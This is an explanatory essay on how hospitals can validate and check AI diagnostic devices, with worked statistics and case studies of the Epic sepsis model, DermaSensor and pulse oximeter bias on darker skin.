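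Catching a gross failure takes far fewer patients. Suppose that the hospital tests 200 patients, of whom 20 are ill, and passes the device if it flags at least 16 of those 20. The chance of passing depends on the device's true sensitivity:

| True sensitivity | Chance of flagging at least 16 of 20 ill patients |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 96% |
| 0.80 | 63% |
| 0.70 | 24% |
| 0.60 | 5% |

This four-week test separates a working device from a badly failed one very well. In the earlier example, withholding became the better choice when the chance of failure reached one in three. If the hospital started from that estimate, a pass would lower it to about 3% and a fail would raise it to 92%. False alarms give further evidence, because a working device would flag about 18 of the 180 healthy patients and a failed one about 72.

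The test is much worse at detecting a moderate decline. A device with a sensitivity of 0.80, no better than the hospital's own doctors, would pass nearly two-thirds of the time. A pass is also almost no evidence about how the device performs on a small subgroup, since a group that makes up 5% of the total would be expected to include only one of the 20 ill patients.

A hospital can save time when testing a device by taking 20 confirmed cases from its archive. This is especially helpful for a rare disease, because if only 1% of patients had it, finding 20 cases would take about 2,000 consecutive patients. But archived cases may be easier than average, because doctors managed to diagnose all of them. The hospital should therefore drop a device that fails on these cases, but still run a silent trial of one that passes.

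### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented example of local validation involves a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Treatment works best when it starts early, but the early signs resemble those of many other conditions. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. It gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, the model did not need FDA review, and no formal system monitored it across hospitals. A hospital therefore had even less outside evidence than it would have had for an authorised device.

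Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. With alerts set to a score of 6 or higher, the model alerted on 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%), a sensitivity of 33%. An alert raised a patient's chance of sepsis from 6.6% to 12%, and no alert lowered it only to 5.4%. The model therefore gave about as little information as the invented device does once it has failed.

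Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from how each side defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic had thus trained the model to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of government agencies and left out scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

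Epic disputed the findings, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low cut-off, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to catch more possible cases, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before launch. A higher cut-off would have reduced false alarms, but it would have missed more than 1,709 patients and could not have improved the AUROC, which does not depend on the cut-off. Epic also conceded much of the case for local validation by saying that every hospital must tune the model first.

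Epic's better point was that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each one. Some hospitals might accept that workload if earlier treatment saved lives, but the study could not show whether earlier treatment would have done so.

A later Michigan evaluation showed that the model's measured accuracy depended heavily on which scores were counted. According to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole stay. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model was apparently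 picking up the doctors' own suspicions. A hospital that tested it on whole stays would have overestimated how much it added to what doctors already suspected.

Results from elsewhere were inconsistent. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites earlier validations in which the original model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the researchers suggested that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients. The Michigan result therefore gave other hospitals good reason to test the model, although it was a poor guide to what they would find.

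### Switching off the alerts in the pandemic

Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, before any of this research appeared, after nurses reported too many of them. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) explains that COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model was giving spurious alerts. One of the paper's authors chaired the hospital's AI committee.

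Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, yet daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The nurses were right that alerts had become more frequent. It is less certain that the extra alerts were wrong, because the study did not measure accuracy and the remaining patients were sicker on average after hospitals cancelled routine surgery. Even accurate alerts could have been unhelpful, since hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial sepsis.

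The episode supports giving frontline staff an easy way to report problems. The nurses' complaints reached the committee within weeks, while the full validation appeared more than a year later. But although the nurses could notice a flood of alerts, they could hardly have noticed that the model had been missing two thirds of sepsis cases in quieter times.

### The revised model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, using a more widely accepted definition of sepsis. It had begun work on the new version in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), so the project predates the Michigan paper of that June. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before clinical use, as STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported from company documents.

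*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits and stays at four health systems. Each system had first tuned the model to its own patients. To compare the systems, the team set the model's cut-off at each one so that it caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
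|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who get an alert | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one, whose AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, at all four systems. But the right cut-off still varied widely between systems. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and Epic's published performance figures would not have shown this.

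The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model isn't reliable in that hour until one is available. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would reduce the share caught there from 60% to about 42%. Each health system would also have had to review or silence 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

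A silent trial would have avoided one of the study's limits. The new model was already sending alerts, and an alert may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers then counted as evidence of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. Michigan had even gone back to the old version before it switched to the new one. Once staff rely on a model, silencing it for a test seems risky, so the easiest time for a silent trial is before launch. The study also did not measure whether the new model reduces deaths, and because every system had tuned the model, the results don't show how it performs untuned.

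As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version and that more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Who tests now

Wong, Currey and colleagues write that health systems commonly install such tools without validating them internally, citing a 2025 study of US hospitals by Nong and colleagues. More recent interviews suggest that most large buyers do some evaluation. The health system UPMC and the research firm KLAS interviewed 27 US healthcare leaders in May and June 2026, as reported in TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers*. Of those whose organisations had deployed AI from outside vendors, 92% said they evaluated it. Only 44% had a dedicated data platform or environment for testing.

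The 92% figure is weak evidence about diagnostic devices, because the tools these organisations had most often deployed were for writing clinical notes and for billing. "Validation" could mean checking that a workflow runs smoothly, and most leaders judged a tool's value by efficiency and productivity. Eleven of the 27 said a lack of money, staff or time held back their AI plans.

Most authorised AI devices read images, so radiologists have had longer to work out a routine, but many have not. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 58% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis. They also interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States in 2024 and found that the usual method was to go back through old reports by hand to see whether the AI had agreed. That method counts the radiologist as right whenever the two differ. Interviewees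 said monitoring was difficult because hospitals set aside no time for it, records lacked the demographic details needed to look for bias, and some vendors could not explain how to monitor their own products.

Testing is hardest for small hospitals, which have fewer ill patients to test the device on and fewer people to do the testing. A hospital that sees ten eligible patients a week would need 20 weeks for the small test that takes the invented hospital four weeks.

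### Sharing the work

Testing each device once, on behalf of many hospitals, could reduce the cost. CHAI has proposed a network of "assurance labs" to evaluate AI models. A lab with data from many institutions could test a device on the 27,800 patients needed for a small subgroup, which hardly any single hospital could do. A small hospital could then use the result without employing a data scientist.

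But a laboratory still tests the device on patients from elsewhere. In the sepsis study, Michigan could not have derived its cut-off of 14 from even a perfectly accurate average across the four health systems. A laboratory also cannot check whether a hospital's new scanner sends usable images or whether its staff respond to alerts.

In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, Coleman and Pencina (2025) oppose building large new testing programmes, which they say would duplicate the FDA's work and, because of their cost, widen the advantage of rich health systems over poor ones. Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, also co-wrote the case for recurring local validation. He and Coleman propose a shared registry in which hospitals using the same device pool summary data on its errors, so that a hospital with unusual results stands out. For some devices, the manufacturer's original test data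 would be reused for periodic rechecks.

Coleman and Pencina's proposal would cost hospitals less, but it would miss much of the problem considered here. It concentrates on devices that may give different outputs for the same input. A locked device that misreads every image from one old scanner is consistent, so it might get no extra monitoring. It would also pass every recheck on the manufacturer's original data, because neither the device nor the data would have changed. Only the further tests on data from health systems, which Coleman and Pencina do allow for, could detect this kind of failure.

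The registry is the more promising half of the plan. The American College of Radiology has launched one, Assess-AI, to monitor imaging AI across the United States, and Chow and colleagues suggest that regional networks could support small hospitals. Pooling data works well for questions that require thousands of patients, such as how accurate a device is in a small subgroup. But a hospital needs about 20 ill patients of its own to find out whether a device has failed badly there.

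## The case for checking each output independently

Coleman's second option is to use the device but confirm its output for each patient by some other means. Local validation measures how often a device is wrong, but a physician with a flagged scan needs to know whether it is wrong about that scan. The invented hospital would need more than ten years to measure the device's sensitivity in a small subgroup, whereas a biopsy could show within days whether the device was right about one patient in that subgroup. The physician doesn't have to know why the device might fail or whether the patient is unusual, as long as the check is accurate enough and makes different mistakes from the device.

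### What makes a check independent

A check is independent if it is no more likely to miss an ill patient the device missed than one the device caught, and no more likely to flag a healthy patient the device wrongly flagged than one the device correctly cleared. Agreement between the check and the device is weak evidence about independence, because two accurate tests agree most of the time by both being right.

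Suppose the hospital runs a second algorithm on the patients flagged by the invented device, and both have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. The device flags 90 ill patients and 90 healthy ones. If the errors are independent, the second algorithm also flags 81 of the ill and 9 of the healthy, so 90% of the patients with two flags are ill. If the second algorithm repeats half of the device's errors, it flags 85 of the ill and 45 of the healthy, and that share drops to 65%. If it repeats all of them, the two algorithms never disagree, which a hospital might find the most reassuring result, but the share stays at 50%, the same as after one flag.

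The simplest check is the doctor's own reading. It is independent only if the doctor records a conclusion before seeing the output, because people who see a machine's answer first tend to shift their own towards it. Doctors can't check some outputs by eye. Ramanathan and Trayanova (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Electrophysiologist*, note that the patterns a network finds in a heart tracing are often invisible to a cardiologist. If a device infers from the tracing that the heart is pumping weakly, the doctor can confirm this with an ultrasound of the heart, but not by rereading the tracing.

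A second doctor who reads the image without seeing the device's output or the first doctor's opinion protects against the first doctor's habits and lapses. But both doctors look at the same image, so if it is blurred or a rib hides the tumour, both may miss the tumour. A different test, such as a biopsy or a laboratory assay, avoids this problem because it measures something else. It is usually the most independent check, but it is often also the slowest and most invasive.

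### Why a second algorithm is a weak check

A second algorithm is quick and needs no extra staff, but it may have been developed in much the same way as the device. Developers often use the same public datasets and start from the same partly trained networks. They also train their algorithms to reproduce the judgements of experts, who make mistakes. Ramanathan and Trayanova note that labelling errors are common even in the standard databases of heart tracings. Two companies' algorithms can make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same mislabelled tracings.

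The largest measurements of shared errors come from language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong in one set, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% expected by chance. Pairs agreed more if they had the same developer, had the same underlying design, or were both accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that errors became more alike as models became more capable, and that using a different design might not be enough to prevent this. A hospital that chose the two best products might therefore find that they share more errors than it expected.

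Language models are only a rough guide to devices that read images. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) offers closer evidence by comparing how two AI models and two dermatologists classified images of skin lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. When both dermatologists were wrong about a lesion, the models were right together or wrong together more often than their separate accuracy would predict, but when both dermatologists were right, the models' errors overlapped no more than chance would predict. The result is tentative because the comparison included only two models and two dermatologists, but it suggests that a second algorithm is least independent of the first on the cases doctors find hardest.

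When two algorithms disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so disagreement is more useful than agreement. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026), an audit of software that outlines structures on medical images, cites earlier studies in which the overlap between several models' outlines helped to detect failures. A hospital could run a second algorithm and have a doctor read the scans on which the two disagree, provided it did not treat agreement as proof that the output was correct.

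Buyers may struggle to find out how much two products have in common. *Comment on “Use of an elastic-scattering spectroscopy and artificial intelligence device”* (Lee and Tung, 2024) complained that a published study of a skin-cancer device gave no information about the device's training data. If neither vendor will say what data it used, the hospital has to run both products on the same confirmed cases and count how often both get the same case wrong.

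### What happens when only the positives are checked

Hospitals have reason to check only flagged patients, since there are fewer of them and a flag usually leads to further tests anyway. Per 1,000 patients, they would make 180 checks if the hypothetical device works and 420 if it has failed. But a failed device would also miss 40 patients instead of 10, and none of them would be checked because they were not flagged.

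The table compares this policy with others. Doctors again have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80, and their errors are independent of the device's. Each cell gives the number if the device works, then the number if it has failed.

| Per 1,000 patients | Patients checked or read | Ill patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the device without checking | 0 / 0 | 10 / 40 | 90 / 360 |
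| Confirm each flag with a perfect test | 180 / 420 | 10 / 40 | 0 / 0 |
| Confirm each flag with a doctor's reading | 180 / 420 | 28 / 52 | 18 / 72 |
| Doctor reads every scan first, and a flag from either counts | 1,000 / 1,000 | 2 / 8 | 252 / 468 |
| Doctor reads every scan without the device | 1,000 / 1,000 | 20 / 20 | 180 / 180 |

Checking only the patients the device flags cannot find the ill patients it misses, even if the check is perfect. A doctor's check increases the number missed, because ill patients are treated only if both the device and the doctor recognise the illness. With a working device, this policy misses 28 ill patients, compared with 20 when doctors work without any device, but false alarms fall from 180 to 18. A hospital might accept this if the treatment were dangerous and a missed patient would soon return with clearer symptoms, but not for a cancer that spreads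 quickly.

A hospital misses the fewest ill patients when a doctor reads every scan and a flag from either the doctor or the device counts. Compared with doctors alone, a working device then finds 18 more ill patients and adds 72 false alarms, or 4 for each additional ill patient found. A failed device finds 12 more but adds 288 false alarms, or 24 for each. That is only slightly better than picking patients at random from those the doctor had cleared, which would add 36 false alarms for each ill patient found.

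These figures depend on the doctors' and the device's errors being independent. If the same patients were hard for both, so that their misses overlapped completely, the combined policy would miss 10 ill patients with a working device and 20 with a failed one, which would find nobody the doctors had missed.

A hospital can limit false alarms by sending patients for another test only when the doctor and device disagree. In the invented example, they would disagree about 260 patients if the device works and 440 if it has failed. If the extra test were perfect, false alarms would fall to 18 with a working device and 72 with a failed one, and the number of missed patients would stay at 2 and 8, respectively.

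### Looking at some of the negatives

A department that checks only the patients the device flags gets some warning if the device fails. The checking work more than doubles, and the share of checks that find disease falls from half to one in seven. If five or fewer of the first 20 flagged patients turn out to be ill, the department has reason to suspect the device. This would happen about 2% of the time with a working device and about 94% of the time with a failed one. At 50 patients a week, a failed device would produce 20 flags in one week.

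This signal appears only if the failure produces false alarms. Suppose instead that sensitivity falls to 0.60 while specificity stays at 0.90, perhaps because a new scanner blurs small tumours. The device then flags 150 patients per 1,000 instead of 180, and 40% of those flagged are ill instead of 50%. The number of missed patients would quadruple, but staff would have slightly less checking to do and little reason to complain.

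Checking a random sample of unflagged patients can reveal this. In the quiet failure, 4.7% of unflagged patients are ill, compared with 1.2% when the device works. Suppose the hospital checks 100 of the unflagged patients in each 1,000 and investigates if four or more are ill:

| State of the device | Ill patients expected in the sample | Chance of finding four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 1.2 | 3% |
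| Sensitivity falls to 0.60, specificity unchanged | 4.7 | 70% |
| Both fall to 0.60 | 6.9 | 92% |

Sampling 100 negatives raises the total checks from 180 to 280 if the device works. The sample must be random, because doctors who choose which negatives to check will pick the ones that worry them and overestimate how many cases the device misses. The check also has to be safe enough for people nobody suspects of being ill, so a second reading of 100 scans is easy to justify but 100 biopsies would not be.

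Sampling protects future patients better than current ones. When both measures have fallen, the sample finds about 7 of the 40 missed patients, and the hospital would have to review the other 480 unflagged scans to find the remaining 33. Completing the sample would also take 20 weeks at 50 patients a week, so the number of flags and the share of them confirmed would still reveal an obvious failure sooner.

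### DermaSensor

The FDA requires a form of checking as a condition of using DermaSensor, a handheld device that helps doctors decide whether to refer a patient with a suspicious skin lesion. The doctor touches its tip to the lesion. The device shines white light into the skin, and an algorithm analyses the light that scatters back. The screen then shows "Monitor" or "Investigate Further". "Investigate Further" comes with a score from 1 to 10 for how similar the lesion is to cancer.

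The FDA authorised the device in January 2024 for use by physicians who are not dermatologists, on patients aged 40 and over. The FDA's *Product Classification* describes this type of device as an "adjunctive second-read device", which a doctor uses after finding a lesion suspicious. The doctor must combine the output with the rest of the clinical assessment and must not use it to confirm a diagnosis. A doctor therefore forms an opinion before seeing the output, and a dermatologist gives another after any referral. When the FDA (2026) later moved melanoma-detection devices for doctors trained in skin cancer into a lower risk class, it called those devices "adjunctive" too.

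The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc*, describes the main trial. Thirty primary care physicians in the United States and Australia scanned 1,579 suspicious lesions on 1,005 people. They did not see the results, and they biopsied every lesion, so researchers could count the device's misses.

Of 224 cancers and severely atypical moles, the device flagged 214 (95.5%), while physicians on their own caught 83%. Five of the ten it missed were melanomas, the most dangerous of the three cancers it looks for. It also flagged 1,074 of the 1,355 harmless lesions, a specificity of 20.7%, compared with 54.2% for the physicians. A flag therefore raised the chance of a high-risk lesion only from 14% to 17%, while a "Monitor" result lowered it to 3%. A policy of confirming positives would leave the more informative negative results unchecked.

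Negative results are also less repeatable. When physicians scanned 64 lesions more than once, a repeat scan agreed with a positive result 95% of the time but with a negative one ("Monitor") only 46%. The FDA called this repeatability low but accepted it in the context of the clinical results. Rescanning with the same device is evidently a poor substitute for an independent check.

Two further studies tested the device as a second opinion. Doctors decided from a picture of a lesion whether to refer the patient, then saw the device's output and could change their decision. In the study with 77 doctors, sensitivity rose from 80.5% to 86.3% and specificity fell from 45.7% to 35.1%. In 248 cases the output led doctors to add a referral they had wrongly omitted, and in 49 it led them to cancel a correct one. A practice could prevent such cancellations by letting the output add a referral but never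 remove one, though this would lead to even more unnecessary referrals.

#### Evidence on darker skin

The trial provides much less evidence about patients with dark skin. Venkatesh, Kadakia and Gilbert (2024), in *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care*, note that 97.1% of its participants were White. Only 12 of the 48 melanomas and severely atypical moles were on Fitzpatrick skin types IV to VI, the three darkest. The device flagged 10 of those 12 and the physicians flagged 8. The FDA took this to suggest a margin of safety, but with only 12 lesions, the device's true sensitivity for these skin types could plausibly be from about 55% to 95%.

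In the study of 77 doctors, sensitivity for melanomas on type IV skin fell from 72.7% to 57.8% after the doctors saw the device's output. That result rests on only two lesions, so it may be due to chance. The study included no melanomas on type VI skin. The FDA advises doctors to base referrals of suspicious pigmented lesions on skin types IV to VI primarily on clinical concern, which means giving their own judgement more weight than the output where there is least evidence about the device.

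According to Practical Dermatology's *FDA Gives Nod to Marketing DermaSensor for Skin Lesion Evaluation*, the FDA also required the manufacturer to test the device further after launch in groups representative of the US population, including those with few melanomas in the earlier studies. The company's postmarket study, which compares physicians' decisions with and without the device's output, began in October 2024 and should finish in September 2027, according to BiotechHunter's *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study*. FindATrial's *Evaluating the DermaSensor device for detecting melanoma* lists 396 planned participants at two sites, in Florida and North Carolina. The entry criteria admit people of any ethnic group but do not mention skin type.

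That may be too small to fill the gap. At the main trial's rates, 396 participants would have about 19 melanomas and severely atypical moles, about five of them on skin types IV to VI. The real numbers could be higher, because the study includes only lesions that look like possible melanomas and the sites may seek out patients with darker skin. But the follow-up of another skin-lesion AI, DERM, shows that routine use can add very little evidence. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* reports final diagnoses for 94 lesions on skin types V and VI. Only two were cancers, one still confined to the surface of the skin. DERM caught both, but two cancers provide almost no evidence about how many it would miss.

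### Whether checking uses up the time saved

A hospital that bought a device to save reading time loses that benefit if a doctor still reads every scan. Zhu (2026) argues in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* that clinicians cannot inspect every output, and that a system should involve them only where they can be expected to improve the result.

How much time a lighter check saves depends mostly on specificity. In *Prospective evaluation of an AI-enabled elastic scattering spectroscopy device*, Jaklitsch, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested DermaSensor's technology on 150 people who had come to dermatology clinics about a lesion they had noticed themselves. The device flagged 138 lesions, including all 22 cancers identified. If a dermatologist had to see every flagged patient, it would have saved 12 of the 150 appointments. Acting only on scores of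 7 or more would have cut the flags to 61 but missed three cancers, one of them a melanoma. The team counted unbiopsied lesions as harmless, so the device may have missed some cancers that the study did not detect.

Venkatesh and colleagues put the average wait for a dermatologist in the United States at 35 days, so unnecessary referrals could delay other patients' diagnoses. They also report that MelaFind, an earlier melanoma device for dermatologists, had a specificity of about 10%. Its maker discontinued it, partly because it led to unnecessary biopsies.

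Checking only the disagreements also takes substantial work. In the NHS chest X-ray trial, radiologists read every X-ray, and experts also reviewed the disagreements. The experts found nearly 5,000 X-rays that needed some action, but these were only about a fifth of those they reviewed.

The invented device has a much higher specificity than DermaSensor, so lighter checking saves more reading. Confirming flags and sampling 100 negatives takes 280 readings per 1,000 patients if the device works and 520 if it has failed, compared with 1,000 if a doctor reads everything. Failure reduces the saving, but the larger loss is the missed patients, which a comparison of reading workload doesn't count.

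Doctors can more easily check every output for a short period. If doctors at the invented hospital read every scan before seeing the device's output for the first four weeks, they would read 200 scans. This would protect those patients while the hospital was least sure that the device worked. With a reliable diagnosis for the unflagged patients too, the hospital would also have the data for the four-week test described earlier. Doctors could then check only the flagged scans and a sample of the unflagged ones, and go back to reading every scan whenever the scanner or the software changed.

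## The case for using the output with less confidence

Coleman's third option is to keep the output but give it less weight. It suits a physician who has a flagged scan and a reason to doubt the device, but no second reader or biopsy to settle the matter in time. The argument for it is that a doubtful output still provides some evidence. Even when the invented device has failed, a flag raises a patient's chance of illness from 10% to 14%. A physician who ignores every flag also loses the much stronger evidence from a device that turns out to work. Doctors already treat patient histories this way, taking them even though a patient may misremember when the pain began.

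A discount costs nothing to buy and delays nobody's care. The hard part is deciding how large it should be.

### From a result to a probability

The *prior probability* is the chance that a patient is ill before anyone sees the result. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more common that result is in ill than in healthy patients. Together they give the *updated probability*. The calculation is simplest in odds, where a 10% chance is 1 to 9:

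updated odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For a flag, the likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, which is the share of healthy patients the device flags. If the invented device works, that is 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 9 gives even odds, or a 50% chance of illness. For an unflagged patient, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.11, which lowers the chance of illness to 1.2%. The failed device's ratios, 1.5 and 0.67, are fairly close to 1, the ratio at which a result would not change the odds at all.

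The same ratio applies to patients with a different prior chance of illness, as long as the device's sensitivity and specificity are the same for them. If a patient's symptoms had already raised that chance to 30%, a flag from the working device would raise it to 79%.

### Working out the discount

A doubtful physician doesn't know which set of ratios to use. Let q be the probability that the device transfers, meaning that it works on this patient as it did in its tests. The physician can average the sensitivity and the false-positive rate over the two cases, and then take the ratio. With q = 0.7:

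sensitivity = 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.81

false-positive rate = 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.19

positive likelihood ratio = 0.81 / 0.19 ≈ 4.3

negative likelihood ratio = 0.19 / 0.81 ≈ 0.23

A flag now raises the chance of illness to 32% instead of 50%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 2.5% instead of 1.2%.

| Probability that the device transfers (q) | Positive likelihood ratio | Chance of illness after a flag | Chance of illness after no flag |
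|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9.0 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 6.7 | 43% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 4.3 | 32% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 25% | 3.6% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 14% | 6.9% |

The chance of illness after a flag falls fastest with the first doubts about the device. Lowering q from 1.0 to 0.9 reduces that chance by seven percentage points, as much as lowering q from 0.7 to 0.5.

A flag is also evidence about the device, because a failed device flags 42% of patients and a working one flags 18%. Once the physician has seen a flag, the probability that the device works on this patient falls from 70% to 50%. The two final answers, 50% if the device works and 14% if it has failed, should therefore be averaged with equal weights, which gives 32%. Weighting them by the 70% and 30% from before the flag gives 39%, which is too high.

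Even after the discount, a flag from the device is slightly stronger evidence of disease than a positive reading by one of the hospital's own doctors, whose sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 give a positive likelihood ratio of 4. The doctor can also use both. If the doctor reads the scan first and suspects disease, the chance of illness is 31%, and it stays there if the device is withheld. With the discounted output, a flag raises the chance to 65% and no flag lowers it to 9%, provided that the doctor and the device make their errors independently.

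The formula assumes that the device is no more likely to fail on ill patients than on healthy ones. To use it, clinicians must also guess how badly the device has failed. If failure meant only that sensitivity and specificity fell to 0.80, a flag at q = 0.7 would still mean a 43% chance of illness.

### Why one confidence setting is not enough

A department might tell its staff to have "70% confidence" in the device. Staff could naturally read this as moving their estimate 70% of the way from the prior to the probability the device's result would normally imply. That gives 38% after a flag, when the correct figure is 32%, and 3.9% after no flag, when the correct figure is 2.5%. Staff would therefore trust flags too much and negative results too little.

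The right discount also depends on how the device might have failed. The table keeps q at 0.7 throughout:

| What may have gone wrong | Chance of illness after a flag | Chance of illness after no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity both fall to 0.60 | 32% | 2.5% |
| Only sensitivity falls to 0.60 | 47% | 2.3% |
| Only specificity falls to 0.60 | 34% | 1.4% |

If a new scanner blurs small tumours, staff should trust the AI device's flags almost as much as before but worry that it has missed tumours in patients it doesn't flag. If the scanner instead produces specks that look like tumours, staff should doubt the flags.

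The change after a negative result is small in percentage points but affects many people. Among 1,000 patients the device does not flag, 12 are ill if it certainly works and about 25 if q is 0.7. A doctor who looks only at percentage points could easily trust the flags less but forget to do the same for negative results. Either change should alter a patient's care only if it moves the probability of illness across the threshold at which the doctor would treat or test.

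### Where the number could come from

One source for q is published tests at other hospitals. Suppose the invented device had kept its accuracy at four outside hospitals and lost it at a fifth. A standard estimate of q for the next hospital is (4 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 0.71. But with only five hospitals, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 96%, and the chance of illness after a flag from 21% to 47%. The estimate also treats the next hospital as a random draw from the same group, although hospitals that publish tests may have better equipment and more staff than those that don't.

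A physician can also consider how closely the patient resembles the people the device was tested on. Age, sex, scanner and setting are easy to compare if the manufacturer has published them, but a patient can match on all four and still have unusual anatomy. Software may one day measure the resemblance directly. Until then, a physician can say that a device tested on adults is less likely to work on a child, but has little basis for putting the probability at 0.6 rather than 0.4.

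Local experience is the best source when it has been collected properly. In the four-week test described earlier, a pass lowered the chance of failure from one in three to about 3%. With q at 0.97, a flag means a 48% chance of illness, so the discount almost disappears. A doctor's memory of the device is much weaker evidence, because striking errors are easier to remember and perhaps nobody followed up the patients it didn't flag.

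Two careful physicians could therefore set q at 0.5 and 0.9 and disagree about whether a flag means 25% or 43%. That is a serious weakness, but refusing to choose a number doesn't avoid it. Taking the output at face value assumes that q is 1, while ignoring it treats it as weaker evidence than even the failed device provides. A rough discount should usually come closer to the truth than either, and calculating the result for a high and a low value of q at least shows whether the disagreement matters for the patient.

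### When the error runs one way

Trusting a device's output less makes sense when nobody knows the direction of its errors. If the device is always wrong in the same direction, it is better to correct for the error.

Suppose a new scanner adds a fixed amount to every score the invented device computes. More patients now exceed the cut-off, so sensitivity rises to 0.95 and specificity falls to 0.60. A doctor who knew only that flags had become less reliable would put a flagged patient's chance of illness at 21%. If the department knew the amount, it could subtract it from every score and restore the device's original performance, with a flagged patient's chance of illness back at 50%. Only lowering confidence in the flags would lose the information that the subtraction recovers.

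Pulse oximeters, which do not use AI, show how hard such a correction can be. An oximeter clips onto a fingertip, shines red and infrared light through it, and estimates the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that carries oxygen. Melanin also absorbs some of the light. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues reported that dangerously low oxygen went undetected nearly three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. They relied on old hospital records and could not adjust for every other difference between the patients.

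Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured the error more carefully. They tested five fingertip oximeters, which the NHS had supplied for home use during the pandemic, on 903 critically ill adults in 24 English intensive care units. Staff took a reading immediately before drawing arterial blood, which gives the true oxygen level, and measured each patient's skin tone with a spectrophotometer. At the same true level, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with dark skin than in those with light skin.

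That small shift had a large effect near the cut-offs. NHS guidance told patients at home to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower. Among dark-skinned patients whose true level was 92% or lower, the oximeters read above 94% between 7.6% and 62.2% of the time, depending on the model. The range for light-skinned patients was 1.2% to 26.9%. Many patients with low oxygen have readings close to the cut-off, so one extra point puts a good number of them above it.

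False alarms, however, became less common as skin tone darkened. A low reading in a dark-skinned patient is therefore a good reason to act, and a normal reading needs more suspicion. A doctor who had learned to distrust every oximeter reading in such patients might ignore a low one.

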